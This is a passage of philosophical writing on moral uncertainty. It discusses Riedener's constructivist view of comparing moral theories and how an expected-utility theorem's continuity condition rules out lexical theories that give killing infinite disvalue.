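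Riedener defends a constructivist account, on which reasonable deliberation about options under uncertainty determines how the units of two theories compare. This gives the comparison a meaning, but Raphael cannot know it in advance and use it to decide whom to help. He first has to make some judgements about cases like this one, and he can then use the theorem to work out which further judgements are consistent with them.

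The theorem also excludes some theories he might think possible. For example, a theory that says killing is worse than any amount of suffering violates the continuity condition, so no expected-utility function represents it. Giving killing an infinite negative value would not solve the problem, because even a tiny probability that the theory was true would then outweigh everything at stake under the other theories.
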